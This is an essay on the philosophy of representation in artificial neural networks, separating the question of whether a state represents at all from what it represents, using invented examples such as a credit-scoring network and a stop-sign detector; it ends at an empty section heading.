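# Broad and narrow questions about representation in artificial systems

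## The two questions and the terms they need

Representation is the relation a map has to the ground it shows, a sentence to the situation it describes, and a thought to whatever it is about. Philosophers have long asked how one physical thing can be about another. Cognitive scientists explain seeing, remembering and planning by supposing that brains contain states that represent the world. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted this vocabulary, writing that an image classifier represents dog heads, or that a language model represents dates and places. Such claims raise two questions. The *general question* is what it is for a system, or a state of it, to represent anything at all. The *specific question* is which content a particular state of a particular system carries.

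Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, a philosophy book first published in 2021, use a credit-scoring example to show how questions about representation come up in ordinary life. A neural network called SmartCredit assesses a bank customer, Lucie, and outputs "550". Lucie wants to know what that output means, what makes it mean that, and which other meaningful states of the system led to it. If she is refused a loan because of the number, she has good reason to want answers, and each question needs a different kind of answer.

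Lucie asks the specific question about one output when she asks what "550" means. The number might mean that she will probably fail to repay, that her file looks like the files of people who failed to repay in the past, or only that the bank should turn her down. She would have to dispute each of these claims in a different way.

When Lucie asks what makes "550" mean that, she wants a general principle that specifies which facts make a state have the content it has. Such a principle is a *content-fixing rule*, and philosophers call the study of these principles metasemantics. A bank clerk could look up the meaning of "550" in a manual and report it correctly without knowing the rule. Cummins (1989) makes a parallel point about language in *Meaning and Mental Representation*. Alfred Tarski's theory of truth gives a truth condition for every sentence of a language, but it doesn't explain why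 any sentence has a truth condition at all, or why it has that one. Similarly, a manual that listed the meaning of every possible SmartCredit score would not give Lucie the rule that fixes those meanings.

Her question about other meaningful states is about the system's internal units, a great many of which took on values as the system turned her application into a number. Some combination of them may have stood for her income. Another may have stood for her ethnicity, although nobody had entered it on a form, and in that case the bank may have a legal problem. This is the specific question again, asked about hidden states that no one designed and no manual lists.

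Lucie never asks the general question, because all her questions take for granted that SmartCredit's states mean something. A sceptic could deny it. On the sceptic's view "550" is a number that happens to go along with bad loans, useful to the bank in the way a falling barometer is useful to a sailor, and it is no more *about* Lucie than the barometer is about the sailor. To settle that dispute one has to say what being about something requires. (There is also an *extent question*, how much else a system must be able to represent if it represents one given thing.)

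### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

Cappelen and Dever compare an ordinary sock with the written sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Both are physical objects, but the sentence is about a tower and a city, while the sock is not about anything. The sentence's ink marks are the *vehicle*, the physical or computational item that does the representing. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, or how it represents the world as being. In this case, the content is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

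Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and is responsible for producing behaviour. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, considers what content then adds to an explanation. If representations interact only through their physical properties, somebody could write a complete causal account of a system, from input to output, without mentioning what any part of it means. For SmartCredit, that account would be a very long list of multiplications and additions. Shea's answer is that content shows how the system connects with its surroundings, meaning the objects it deals with and the problem it has to solve. The list would be just as true of SmartCredit in a world without banks, so it would not explain why the arithmetic is any good for deciding who gets a loan in this one.

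A vehicle need not look like what it represents or have any grammar. Cummins mentions Paul Revere's lanterns, the signal lights that showed American colonists in 1775 which route British troops were taking. A lantern has no subject or verb, but the signal expressed a whole proposition. Likewise, being a bare number does not prevent "550" from representing something about Lucie.

Some information in a system has no vehicle of its own. Cummins gives the example of a word processor searching for a word. The program compares a character with the second letter of the target only if the previous character matched the first letter. During that comparison, the fact that the first letter matched is implicit in the stage the program has reached, but the program creates no data structure with that content. This matters for answering Lucie's question about hidden states, because a system can depend on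 a fact without containing any item that represents it.

Research on neural networks often uses the word "feature" for both the vehicle and the content of a representation. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. In a 2020 paper on circuits in vision networks, Olah and colleagues mostly use "feature" for something inside the network, such as an edge detector or a curve detector, but they also write of the network recognising dog-related features, such as heads, which are out in the world. In a 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but they sometimes call a direction in the network's activity a feature. The essay recommends asking two questions separately, since a researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other: what a model represents (dogs, or merely fluffy-looking things?)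 and which part of the model does the representing (a single unit, or a pattern spread over many?).

*Misrepresentation* occurs when a state has a content and the world does not match that content. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" misrepresents, but a damp sock cannot. The damp may be a sign that the sock's owner stepped in a puddle, in the sense in which smoke means fire. If the damp came from the washing machine instead, the person who inferred the puddle was mistaken, not the sock.

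An example in Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, shows how slippery this becomes with instruments. In a sound thermometer, a column of alcohol 3.5 centimetres high goes with a temperature of 10°C. Now make a small hole in the glass, so that a little alcohol leaks out. The column may stand at 3.5 centimetres when the temperature is really 12°C. The natural verdict is that the thermometer misrepresents the temperature. But consider what the height of the column strictly guarantees. It guarantees only that *either* the glass is intact and the temperature is 10°C, *or* there is a hole of a certain size and the temperature is somewhat higher, and so on through every possible fault. If that long disjunction were the content, the holed thermometer would be right after all, and so would every other thermometer, always. A theory of content that makes error impossible has gone wrong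 somewhere. (Some readers will reply that a thermometer represents nothing and that only the person reading it does. Ryder allows that this may be so, but points out that people can read the thing only because its state depends so closely on the temperature.)

Whether SmartCredit made a mistake about Lucie also depends on what her score meant. Suppose another bank lends to her and she repays in full. If "550" meant that she would default, it misrepresented her. If it meant that her file resembled the files of past defaulters, it may have been accurate. If it meant that she had, say, a 30 per cent chance of defaulting, her repayment does not show that the score was wrong, since most people with that chance repay.

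### Inside the network

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit receives numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes on f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where f is some fixed function. To train a credit-scoring network, engineers start with more or less arbitrary weights, feed in the file of a past borrower whose history they know, and compare the output with what the borrower did. An algorithm then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the outputs fit the records fairly well. Nobody decides what a given unit stands for during this process. The programmer of a handwritten scoring formula could point to the variable for income, but a trained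 network may have no such variable, and if something in it does play that role, researchers have to find it.

Researchers look for representations in a network's internal activity. The network's units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes on a value when an input passes through. The list of values in a layer is its activation vector. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that this vector is usually pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. Points can lie close together or far apart, and they can fall within regions or along directions. In a language model, the points for "country", "town" and "city" might lie in one cluster, and those for "income", "payment" and "costs" in another some way off. A vehicle of representation might therefore be a single unit,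 but it could equally be a region or a direction to which thousands of units contribute.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property off this activity. To look for home ownership in SmartCredit, they would collect the activation vectors for many applicants, note which applicants own their homes, and train the classifier on the pairs. The simplest probe is linear. It learns one weight per unit, multiplies each unit's value by its weight, and classifies the applicant as an owner if the total passes a threshold. If the probe is accurate on applicants outside its own training set, the activity contains information about home ownership in a form that is easy to extract. But the probe is separate from SmartCredit, so its success doesn't show whether SmartCredit uses that information.

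An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's internal activity, made to see how the output changes. If the probe has found a direction v that seems to correlate with home ownership, a researcher can replace an applicant's activation vector a with a + cv, for some number c, and run the rest of the network. A change in the score shows that later processing is sensitive to that direction, but it does not yet show what the direction stands for. Williams counts work with probes, and work on "editing" a model's representations, among the research that assumes from the start that it is appropriate to describe these systems in terms of representation. An experimenter who trains a probe for home ownership has therefore usually assumed some answer to the general question.

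The word "state" also leaves a choice open. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, asks what the vehicles in a network are and what format they have, and argues against looking for a single answer to either question. A network may contain several sorts of vehicle in several formats, much as a language contains both words and sentences. That seems right, or at least it is sensible not to rule it out in advance. It also means that a claim about what "the model" represents is incomplete without the relevant layer, unit or direction.

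### Where the wording comes from

The terms "broad" and "narrow" go back to Cappelen and Dever's section "Broad and Narrow Questions about Representation". Their narrow question is whether the outputs of AI systems are about anything at all. Their broader questions include how much content the outputs have and what that content is. They have a reason for these labels, since whether an output is about anything is the least one can ask of it. But a question can also be called broad because it covers every system, and narrow because it concerns a single state of a single system, which nearly reverses the labels. The terms "general" and "specific" follow this second usage and avoid the clash. The general question also covers more than Cappelen and Dever's narrow one, because it includes what representing consists in as well as whether AI outputs do it.

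*Broad content* and *narrow content* are a separate pair of terms. Broad content depends on the thinker's environment, so two internally identical thinkers could mean different things by "water" if different liquids filled their lakes. Narrow content depends only on what is inside the thinker. One can ask both the general and the specific question about either kind of content.

The distinction is older than the labels. Cummins opens his book by separating two problems with deliberately similar names. The *Problem of Representations*, in the plural, is the problem in empirical science of finding out which states and processes play the role of representations in a system, and how to characterise them. Orthodox computationalists proposed symbolic data structures, while connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, proposed activation levels or connection strengths. The *Problem of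 Representation*, in the singular, is the problem in philosophy of science of saying what the relation between a representation and its content is. Cummins thinks that scientists mostly take content as given when they build their theories. Using a metaphor from Daniel Dennett, he describes this as a kind of loan. If nobody can explain the representation relation in a way that fits the theory, he thinks the theory is to that extent ill founded.

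These two problems don't correspond to the specific and the general question, because the plural problem is about vehicles. One could solve it for SmartCredit by showing that its representations are directions in the fourth layer, and still not know what any of those directions represents. The specific and general questions come from a distinction Cummins draws a few pages later, between "meaningfulness" and "meaning". A theory of meaningfulness explains what gives things of a certain sort any meaning at all, while a theory of meaning explains what gives a particular thing its particular meaning. By the end of the chapter he has turned this distinction into two questions about the mind: what it is for something mental to be a representation, and what it is for a representation to have one content rather than another.

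Later writers repeat the two questions, often together. Shea describes the naturalist's project as explaining what makes something a representation and what gives it the content it has. Williams asks whether language models can represent anything and, if so, what. Ryder gives each question its own chapter. In the chapter on the general question, *Problems of representation I* (2009), he shows that much depends on what "representation" means. On the most minimal notion, a system has mental representations if a description that is both psychological and about something is true of it. Suppose a Labrador hears "Walkies!" and fetches its leash. On Dennett's view, the dog believes that a walk is coming if treating it as a believer is the best way to predict what it does, even if a different internal condition led it to the leash each time. What Ryder calls the thin notion also requires an identifiable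 state in the dog that makes the description true. Without such a state, the dog would still have the belief on Dennett's view, but it would have no representation on the thin notion.

A claim of the form "this state of this system represents X" needs at least the thin notion, because it is about a particular state. Some philosophers, including William Ramsey, also require the state to do a recognisably representational job. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a collection of papers on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon report a marked lack of agreement across these fields about what "representation" means. In the same collection, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept used in AI differs fundamentally from the one used in cognitive science, including on whether representations can misrepresent.

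Cummins thinks the general question is hopeless when asked without qualification. He argues that we should ask what mental representation must be for a given theory of cognition to be both true and explanatory, rather than simply what it is, and that the answer may differ from theory to theory. Shea, who reaches a similar view, suspects that no single property fixes content in every kind of system. If they are right, the general question has to be asked about one kind of system at a time, and an answer that works for rats or honeybees may not carry over to SmartCredit. Even then, it would be a different question from what "550" means.

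Cummins thought it rather obvious that a theory can explain why things of some sort have any meaning without telling us what each of them means. He found it less obvious whether a theory that explains why each thing has its particular meaning must also explain why it has any meaning at all. The theories he went on to examine were all meant as theories of meaning, and he thought each also provided a theory of meaningfulness.

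## Why a theory has to answer both questions

Cummins thought that each theory of meaning he examined brought a theory of meaningfulness with it. The two questions are still worth separating, because people often answer only one of them. A philosopher may argue that a network's states function as representations without saying what they represent. A researcher may publish a list of what each unit stands for and give no reason why the entries are right. Many engineers answer neither question, because they regard all talk of representation as a figure of speech.

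### A theory as a function

We can treat a theory of representation as a mathematical function, a rule that returns exactly one output for each input. The input x is a state of a system, together with the facts about it that are relevant according to the theory, such as its causes, effects or history. The output T(x) is either a content or the value "none". A good theory returns the content that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris for the written sentence about the tower, and "none" for the sock. The general question is which inputs get a content at all, and why, while the specific question is which content they get.

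A theory of what x means should not include x's meaning among the facts it starts from, or it would explain nothing. As Egan describes this requirement in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, a theory of mind is usually expected to give at least a sufficient condition for a state to have a particular content, without using words like "means" or "believes". A theory about an artefact could start from its designers' intentions, but those have contents of their own, so the theory would rely on content that comes from people.

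Egan gives a related account of an adding machine, using two functions. A *realization function* groups the machine's physical states into numerals, and an *interpretation function* assigns a number to each numeral. The machine adds if the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5, and so on for other pairs. Asking what makes something a vehicle then amounts to asking what justifies the realization function, and asking where meanings come from amounts to asking what justifies the interpretation function.

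The interpretation needs justifying because many interpretations can fit the same machine. Suppose f assigns numbers to the numerals so that f(s₃) = f(s₁) + f(s₂) whenever s₁ and s₂ cause s₃. If we define g(s) = 2f(s), then g(s₃) = 2f(s₁) + 2f(s₂) = g(s₁) + g(s₂), so g fits the workings of the machine as well as f does. A farmer who knows that the machine adds still can't tell from this whether the state it has just reached stands for five eggs or ten.

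### Representing nothing in particular

A theory could answer only the general question, for example by counting a state as a representation whenever it carries information that later processing uses to guide behaviour. Cappelen and Dever describe an imaginary network, StopSignDetector, that turns on a light when it receives a picture of a stop sign. If the light is connected to a car's brakes, it counts as a representation under this theory. But the theory doesn't settle whether the light is ever wrong, because that depends on what the light represents, and there are several possible contents.

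| The light comes on because of | If it means "there is a stop sign here" | If it means "the picture has a certain red-and-white pattern" | If it means "the car should brake here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a stop sign at a junction | correct | correct | correct |
| a picture of a wall to which a prankster has added the pattern | wrong | correct | wrong |
| a stop sign lying in the back of a lorry on the motorway | correct | correct | wrong |
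| a loose wire, in front of a bare wall | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The case of the loose wire shows that a theory can classify a state as an error without specifying its exact content. The theory only has to narrow the candidate contents until the remaining ones all imply the same thing about whether the state is in error. In the cases of the lorry and the doctored wall, the candidates have different implications, and those are the cases in which somebody has to decide what to repair. If the light means that there is a stop sign, the network misclassified the wall and needs more training. If it means that the pattern is present, the network was correct, and the mistake was to connect a pattern detector to the brakes.

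We can't use a theory that doesn't explain content to choose between these diagnoses. Such a theory also supports few predictions. For example, someone who knows only that the light represents something has no more reason to expect it at a junction than anywhere else.

A worse problem is that such a theory hasn't really answered the general question. In *Representation and mental representation*, Rupert (2018) recounts the philosopher Fred Dretske's argument that a state which merely indicates something is not yet a representation. As Dretske defines indication, a state can't indicate what isn't so, and he thought the ability to get things wrong was central to our concept of representation, if anything is. Egan calls the connection between definite content and error constitutive. If nothing settles the condition under which a state is accurate, nothing makes any occurrence of it an error.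 So a state represents only if it could be in error, which requires fairly specific content, and a theory that can't supply that content can't show that the state represents.

A theory of representation has to account for what settles a thing's meaning, even though investigators often know that something has a meaning without knowing which. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, yet archaeologists are confident that the tablets are writing because they think that scribes used the signs in ways that gave each a meaning. If they had reason to think that nothing ever settled what any sign meant, they would call the marks decoration.

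The question of content also depends on the question of status. When the light comes on, there is usually a junction nearby and a paved road underneath, and current is flowing through the bulb. For one of these conditions to be the *content* of the light, the light must count as mistaken when it comes on without that condition, and only a representation can be mistaken. Assigning a content to a state therefore assumes that the state represents.

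### Labels without a rule

Anyone who answers only the specific question ends up with a list of outputs and their contents, with no explanation of why each output has the content it does. Cappelen and Dever show what is missing by imagining a perverse programmer who tampers with SkinVision, a phone app that assesses photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. The programmer leaves the network alone and changes only the words on the screen, so that a user who would have seen a warning about a mole now sees a verdict of murder. The network still processes the same photographs in the same way, and the new words give no reason to think anyone has been murdered. Similarly, if someone labelled StopSignDetector's light "giraffe", it would still light up at junctions.

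The words on the screen, then, don't fix the content by themselves, though they might still help to fix it alongside other facts. If drivers had grown up with dashboards on which "giraffe" lit up at stop signs, the word would by now have a second meaning. The example also leaves open the possibility that the system has no content, in which case neither "giraffe" nor the normal label would describe any.

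Lists are also easy to make. Someone can pair ten labels with a network's ten outputs in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Every pairing answers the specific question for every output, and no pairing contains a reason to prefer it to the others. A list doesn't explain its omissions either. If it has no entry for the processor's temperature, that is only because its author didn't write one.

The natural defence of the honest label is that "stop sign" predicts when the light will come on and "giraffe" does not. This is a good reason to prefer it, but it goes beyond the list because it relies on a rule for fixing content, roughly that an output means whatever condition best predicts it. Anyone who gives this reason must defend the rule. That will be hard, because the condition that best predicts the light includes every case that fools the network, just as the long disjunction included every case that fooled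 the holed thermometer.

### Alfred and the evidence-only view

Cappelen and Dever start from the premise that the outputs of AI systems seem to have the same contents as the matching human utterances. Alfred, a sceptic they invent, sees no need for a theory to explain how they could. He considers it "loose talk" to say that SkinVision tells a user that a mole is dangerous. On his view, T(x) is "none" for every state of every such system, so there are no contents to specify.

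Alfred can point out that a hammer does useful work without being about nails. The figures on a calculator mean something to the person reading them, but perhaps that person supplies all the meaning. Outputs might be only *causal prods*, which push people towards beliefs and actions as a draught pushes someone to close the window. If so, Alfred need not worry about the perverse programmer, because the verdict of murder is just a prod in an unhelpful direction.

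But Alfred still has to explain why some prods are more helpful than others. The warning about the mole is helpful because such warnings tend to go with cancer. This gives Alfred a more careful position, which Cappelen and Dever discuss as the No-Content-Just-Evidence view. On this view, the light on StopSignDetector is evidence of a stop sign, as a wet pavement is evidence of rain, but it doesn't mean that there is a stop sign. People can rely on the light because they know the network detects stop signs reliably.

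A detector can only be reliable about something in particular. By calling the device a "reliable stop-sign detector", Alfred has already specified its target, and he needs to explain where that target comes from.

He will probably point to the training, in which engineers used thousands of pictures, some labelled as containing a stop sign. But this procedure guarantees only that the light responds to some property S that most of the positive examples share and most of the negative ones lack. Being a stop sign is one such property. Another could be a certain mixture of edges and colours, or something people have no word for. The training favours the network for sorting these pictures correctly, which it can do by responding to any property that separates them.

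Adversarial images show that S and stop signs can occur separately, even though they occurred together in the training pictures. An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, in order to change a network's output. With the right alteration, the light stays off for a picture that plainly contains a stop sign, or turns on for a picture without one.

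Suppose an adversarial picture contains S but no stop sign, and it turns the light on. If the light is evidence of S, nothing has gone wrong, because S is there. To call it a false alarm, as researchers who work on these images do, Alfred has to judge the light by whether a stop sign is present, even where the light follows S. Correlation alone can't justify that standard, because the light correlates more closely with S than with stop signs.

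#### Reliability without content

To develop a theory of reliability that picks out the right target without mentioning content, Alfred would need to settle two things: the property that the light is evidence for, and the *reference class*, the population of cases over which to count hits and misses. The light's reliability depends on both choices, as some invented figures show. Suppose that on ordinary roads the light comes on 1,000 times, and a stop sign is present on 990 of those occasions. The probability of a stop sign, given the light, is 0.99. A security tester then puts together a collection of awkward pictures. Of the 1,000 that turn on the light, 500 contain a stop sign, so the probability is 0.5. Both figures are correct. The probability of S, given the light, is 0.999 in both populations.

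The property with the best score is S, and if we choose it, adversarial images don't count as false alarms. If Alfred restricts the count to normal conditions, he has to explain what makes a road normal and a tester's collection abnormal, and S still scores higher than stop signs on the normal roads, 999 to 990.

I think his best move is to let the users decide. Drivers care about stop signs, not S, and they drive on roads, so roads are the reference class. A false alarm is then when the light disappoints a driver. On this account, all the content belongs to the drivers' beliefs and wishes, not to the light.

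That view is coherent, but it implies that error is not a fact about the network. The same light in front of the same doctored wall is a success for a vandal who wants to find pictures with property S. The view is also hard to apply to hidden states that nobody has wanted to consult, such as the one in SmartCredit that may have stood for Lucie's ethnicity. No users have interests that could make the state evidence of ethnicity in particular, rather than of the neighbourhoods and surnames that correlate with it.

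Alfred could instead look at why the training worked as it did. The labels came from people who were looking for stop signs. They would have labelled a picture of S without a stop sign "no" and a picture of a stop sign without S "yes". If the light had come on for the first picture, the algorithm would have adjusted the weights to make that less likely. So stop signs are the target even though the light follows S more closely, and this doesn't depend on what any driver wants. But Alfred would then be using the state's history to say what the state is supposed to detect and when it is in error. Philosophers who hold teleological theories use the same kind of fact to fix content.

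Cappelen and Dever conjecture that the two strategies merge in this way, so that a full theory of evidence would explain what a theory of content is meant to explain. They acknowledge elsewhere in the book that they have not refuted Alfred. He can keep to the drivers' interests if he accepts the drawbacks. But he can't keep the phrase "reliable stop-sign detector", which implies a standard of error, and claim that it raises no question about content.

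Cappelen and Dever also think explanation needs specific contents. If a car brakes hard in front of a blank wall, "the network took the wall for a stop sign" and "the network responded to S" are different explanations. We can't choose between them by saying only that the light was evidence of various things to various degrees.

### One condition for both questions

Dretske's theory provides the best reason to think there is only one question. Rupert states it formally. Let v be the activation of some unit in a subject's mind. Then v carries the information i when i is the smallest collection of conditions such that, given v, at least one of them is certain to hold, so P(i | v) = 1. If the subject sometimes mistakes horses for cows, v carries the information "cow or horse", which by definition can't be false when v occurs.

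Suppose that whenever v is active, the subject crosses the barn to fetch a milking stool. If there is a cow in the barn, the stool is useful, and this success strengthens the link between v and fetching the stool. If the animal is a horse, the stool is no use and the link isn't strengthened. Through this learning, v gradually acquires the function of indicating cows, although horses still activate it and P(cow | v) is less than 1. From then on, when a horse activates v, the subject is *wrong*. The same learning made v a representation and determined that it represents cows.

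A single condition can answer both questions without making them the same question. For example, the rule "take the square root" determines which real numbers have a real square root, namely zero and the positive numbers, and what that root is. But a schoolchild can know that 2 has a square root and −4 has no real one without being able to work out the first decimal of √2.

A change in the subject's history can also alter what v represents without altering whether it represents. If the barn had held goats too, and the stool had been useful with both goats and cows, then on Dretske's theory v would represent something like "animal to be milked". Without the learning, v would be only an indicator and would represent nothing.

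Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argues that treating the two questions as one has done real damage. He distinguishes the functional role of representing from the content that goes with the role, and complains that most accounts either conflate them or ignore the role. As a result, philosophers have treated some theories as competitors when they are complementary, with one explaining the role and the other the content. Suppose one philosopher holds that states represent when they stand in for things in planning, and another holds that a state's content is whatever it had the function of indicating. Both may be right, so arguing over who has the better theory of representation would be pointless.

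Rupert answers the general question, but only for the kind of system he cares about. He can seem to answer just the specific question, because he takes no stand on representation as such. His view is compatible both with there being no such kind and with nearly everything representing. But he does give conditions for *mental* representation. A unit must belong to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour, its contribution must rest partly on its responding to the very things it represents, and it must owe this role to distinctively cognitive processes. One of his examples of such a process is backpropagation of error, the method engineers use to adjust the weights in neural networks.

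### Different rules for different systems

That restriction may be wise. Shea, a pluralist about content, doubts that any single property fixes it. He recommends starting from models in psychology and neuroscience that already predict behaviour well, and asking what the contents in each model depend on. The answer may involve correlations in some cases and, in others, a structural correspondence like that between a map and a town. Egan goes a little further and allows that "representation" may cover a mix of different things, with no interesting general answer to what it is to function as a representation.

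Even if pluralists are right, we can still demand that a theory answer the general question, because the answer doesn't have to be a single formula. A mathematical function can have different formulas over different ranges. The absolute value of x, for example, is x when x is zero or more, and −x when x is less than zero. Similarly, a pluralist theory can use one rule for systems of kind A and another for systems of kind B, but each rule must determine both when there is content and what that content is.

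A pluralist must also say which rule applies to which system. Without a principle for deciding this, a theorist could write a new rule for each awkward case, and the theory would become another list of labels. Shea's principle, broadly, is that a rule should be included only if it explains how systems manage to behave as they do in their surroundings.

The extra task is harder with artificial systems, which may not fall under any rule devised for animals. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) hold that the rules that fix content could have been different, that the rules for AI will be to some extent alien to us, and that we may need higher-order principles to guide our choice of rule. On this view, someone who says that a network represents stop signs must be ready to say which rule gives it that content, and why a rule for honeybees or people should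 apply to it.

### Getting on without a theory

At a machine-learning conference in 2017, the researcher Ali Rahimi compared his field to alchemy because its methods often worked without anyone knowing why. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that machines usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Cappelen and Dever mention this dispute when discussing why engineers dismiss philosophical questions. If engineers can do without a mathematical theory of their networks, they can surely do without a philosophical theory of what the networks represent.

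Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, admits that the lack of an agreed theory of content has hardly slowed cognitive scientists either. They have appealed to representations to explain how people reach for objects and parse sentences.

Engineers can build a network that brakes at stop signs without a theory of representation, using labelled pictures and a way to count mistakes. But the fact that the network works doesn't settle what it represents. Similarly, steam engines ran for a century before anyone could say how efficient an engine could possibly be.

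Shea gives examples from the sciences of the mind, such as whether a certain system of neurons represents other people's goals or only the patterns of their movements, and whether infants represent what others believe or just keep track of what others do. Researchers can agree about everything a system responds to and everything it makes the creature do, and still disagree about what it represents. More data of the same sort won't settle the disagreement, because the researchers lack a principle for working out from such facts what the system represents.

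Egan offers a deeper version of the engineers' objection. In her view, the theory proper of a cognitive capacity consists of the mathematical function the mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and the facts about which external conditions regularly accompany which internal states. Strictly speaking, she thinks, this is enough to explain both success and failure. Content belongs to what she calls a gloss, which scientists add to show how the mathematics relates to the capacity they set out to explain, such as seeing or grasping.

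Shea would reply, as he does to any purely causal account, that an explanation without content leaves out the system's connection with its surroundings. This reply is persuasive against a description that covers only what happens inside the system, but less so against Egan, whose theory proper already includes the regular links between inner states and outer conditions.

Yet Egan still has to answer both questions, and doesn't claim otherwise. She requires contents to be definite and misrepresentation to be possible, and she counts something as a representation only if it is a causally active structure that scientists have identified and assigned a content. Her account differs in that the function takes as input the explainer's purpose as well as the facts about the system. For example, a state in a frog's brain makes the frog's tongue shoot out at passing flies. For a biologist explaining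 how the frog lives in its pond, the state represents a fly, but for one explaining how the frog's eye and brain pick out a target, it may be better described as representing a small dark moving thing.

The same would apply to StopSignDetector. A road-safety inspector could say that the light represents stop signs, a researcher studying adversarial images could say that it represents S, and they would not be contradicting each other. But each would have to state the purpose of their description, because Egan's function returns no definite content without one.

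## Deciding whether a system represents anything

Suppose a researcher studying a network that sorts photographs finds a unit that is active for 95 of 100 dog pictures and 4 of 100 other pictures. When she disables it, the network's accuracy on dog pictures falls from 94% to 61%. She wants to write that the unit represents dogs, but a colleague doubts that it represents anything.

To answer him, she has to name the vehicle, choose a standard for what counts as a representation, test the unit against it, and say what passing would not settle. The answer depends heavily on the standard. According to *What are we talking about?*, a paper on the concept of representation in neuroscience, some researchers use "representation" for a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus, while others reserve it for a model of the world that works offline.

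Naming the vehicle takes care. The unit's activity on one photograph is informative only because the unit would have been inactive for most others. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore treats the vehicle as a pattern of activations, meaning all the activation vectors a network produces over a task's inputs. So a claim about the dog unit should specify which pictures it covers. It should also be limited to that unit, since disabling one unit doesn't test the rest of its layer.

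### Carrying information

On the weakest standard, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) define this standard in *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. Under their definition, an internal state r represents a feature x if r depends statistically on x and the dependence isn't spurious. Any non-constant function of some data then represents the data.

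The dog unit passes easily. Someone guessing whether a picture from the collection of 200 shows a dog starts with one bit of uncertainty, as with a fair coin. Seeing whether the unit is active removes about 0.74 of that bit on average, but the amount depends on the collection. If only one picture in a hundred showed a dog, about four in five of the pictures that activated the unit would show something else.

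This standard is useful because anyone with the data can apply it, and engineers can compare the internal codes of different networks without first settling a philosophical dispute. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think the engineering use of "representation" is well motivated, and object only when people draw conclusions from it about what models represent in the philosophers' sense.

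But almost everything meets this standard. Baker and colleagues note that a person's heart rate would represent their excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunlight. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that a rock also carries information, although it lacks a thermometer's function of representing temperature. Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning that I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X) for any two variables X and Y. Dogs therefore carry as much information about the unit as the unit carries about dogs, but nobody thinks that dogs represent the unit.

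The standard also does not account for mistakes. Baker and colleagues describe someone who, after putting on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the person's visual system misrepresents the object's location. Yet its states depend on the scene as closely as before, so they carry just as much information.

A stricter standard requires the information to be usable. The signals that leave the eye contain enough information to identify a face, since later stages of the brain do identify it, but a simple decoder can't extract the face's identity from those signals. Many neuroscientists therefore say that a brain area represents a property only if a linear decoder can read the property from the area's activity. Whether information is usable depends on what is using it, just as an encrypted file is readable only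 to someone with the key. The dog unit's information is in an easily usable format, since a later layer needs only one connection to pick up the unit's activity. But as Baker and colleagues stress, decoding shows only how a system could use the information.

### What a detector does

Use alone may not be enough either. In "Demands on a representational theory", the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey compares inner representations to the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, solid spheres kept the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Once Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, the stars could stand still in empty space and the spheres no longer explained anything, but he kept them anyway. Ramsey thinks that scientists of the mind have done the same with representations. In his view, the notion helps explain the mind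 in theories on which it manipulates symbols, as a computer program does. Researchers then applied the notion to neural networks, where he argues it mostly explains nothing.

Ramsey asks readers to imagine a purely mechanical account of some mental ability. The account would have to include inner states that respond to particular inputs, and on a popular usage of "represent", those states already represent the inputs. The mechanical account therefore counts as representational, and it is hard to see what a non-representational theory could look like. The claim that minds work by representing things should be interesting and might prove false, but this usage makes it nearly impossible to deny.

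Ramsey therefore sets the *job description challenge*: anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how its role in the system amounts to representing. He argues that a mere detector fails this challenge. The float in a toilet cistern, for example, rises with the water until it shuts the inlet valve. Its height carries information about the water level, and the cistern depends on it, but we can explain all this with buoyancy and a lever. The dog unit also turns on under certain conditions and affects other parts of the system. In Ramsey's terms, it may be only a causal mediator, a link between input and output.

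Rupert replies on behalf of detectors, using an example from Fred Dretske. When an opera singer's voice breaks a glass, the meaning of the words has nothing to do with the breaking. The worry is that a detector's content is equally irrelevant to its effects. Rupert accepts that physical properties do all the triggering. Following Dretske, however, he distinguishes the cause that triggers a process from the *structuring cause*, which explains why the process has its shape. The dog unit's activity triggers a change in the output, and the change is towards "dog" rather than "chair" because most of the training pictures that activated the unit showed dogs. The unit's relation to dogs therefore has a role that the song's meaning lacks, because it explains the wiring.

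But a manufacturer also fits a float in a cistern because the float's height follows the water. Rupert's conditions for mental representation still exclude the cistern, because it doesn't explain intelligent behaviour and owes nothing to learning. But these conditions concern what surrounds the float and how it got there, and the float could do the same job in a system that met them. They therefore won't satisfy someone who thinks that representing is a special kind of job. Rupert can accept this because he regards mental representation as a theoretical posit, which scientists may define as they like and should judge by how well the resulting models explain behaviour. His standard suits a researcher who wants to know whether the dog unit's link with dogs helps to explain what the network does, but she can't use it to find out whether the unit does anything that a detector does not.

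### The presupposition problem

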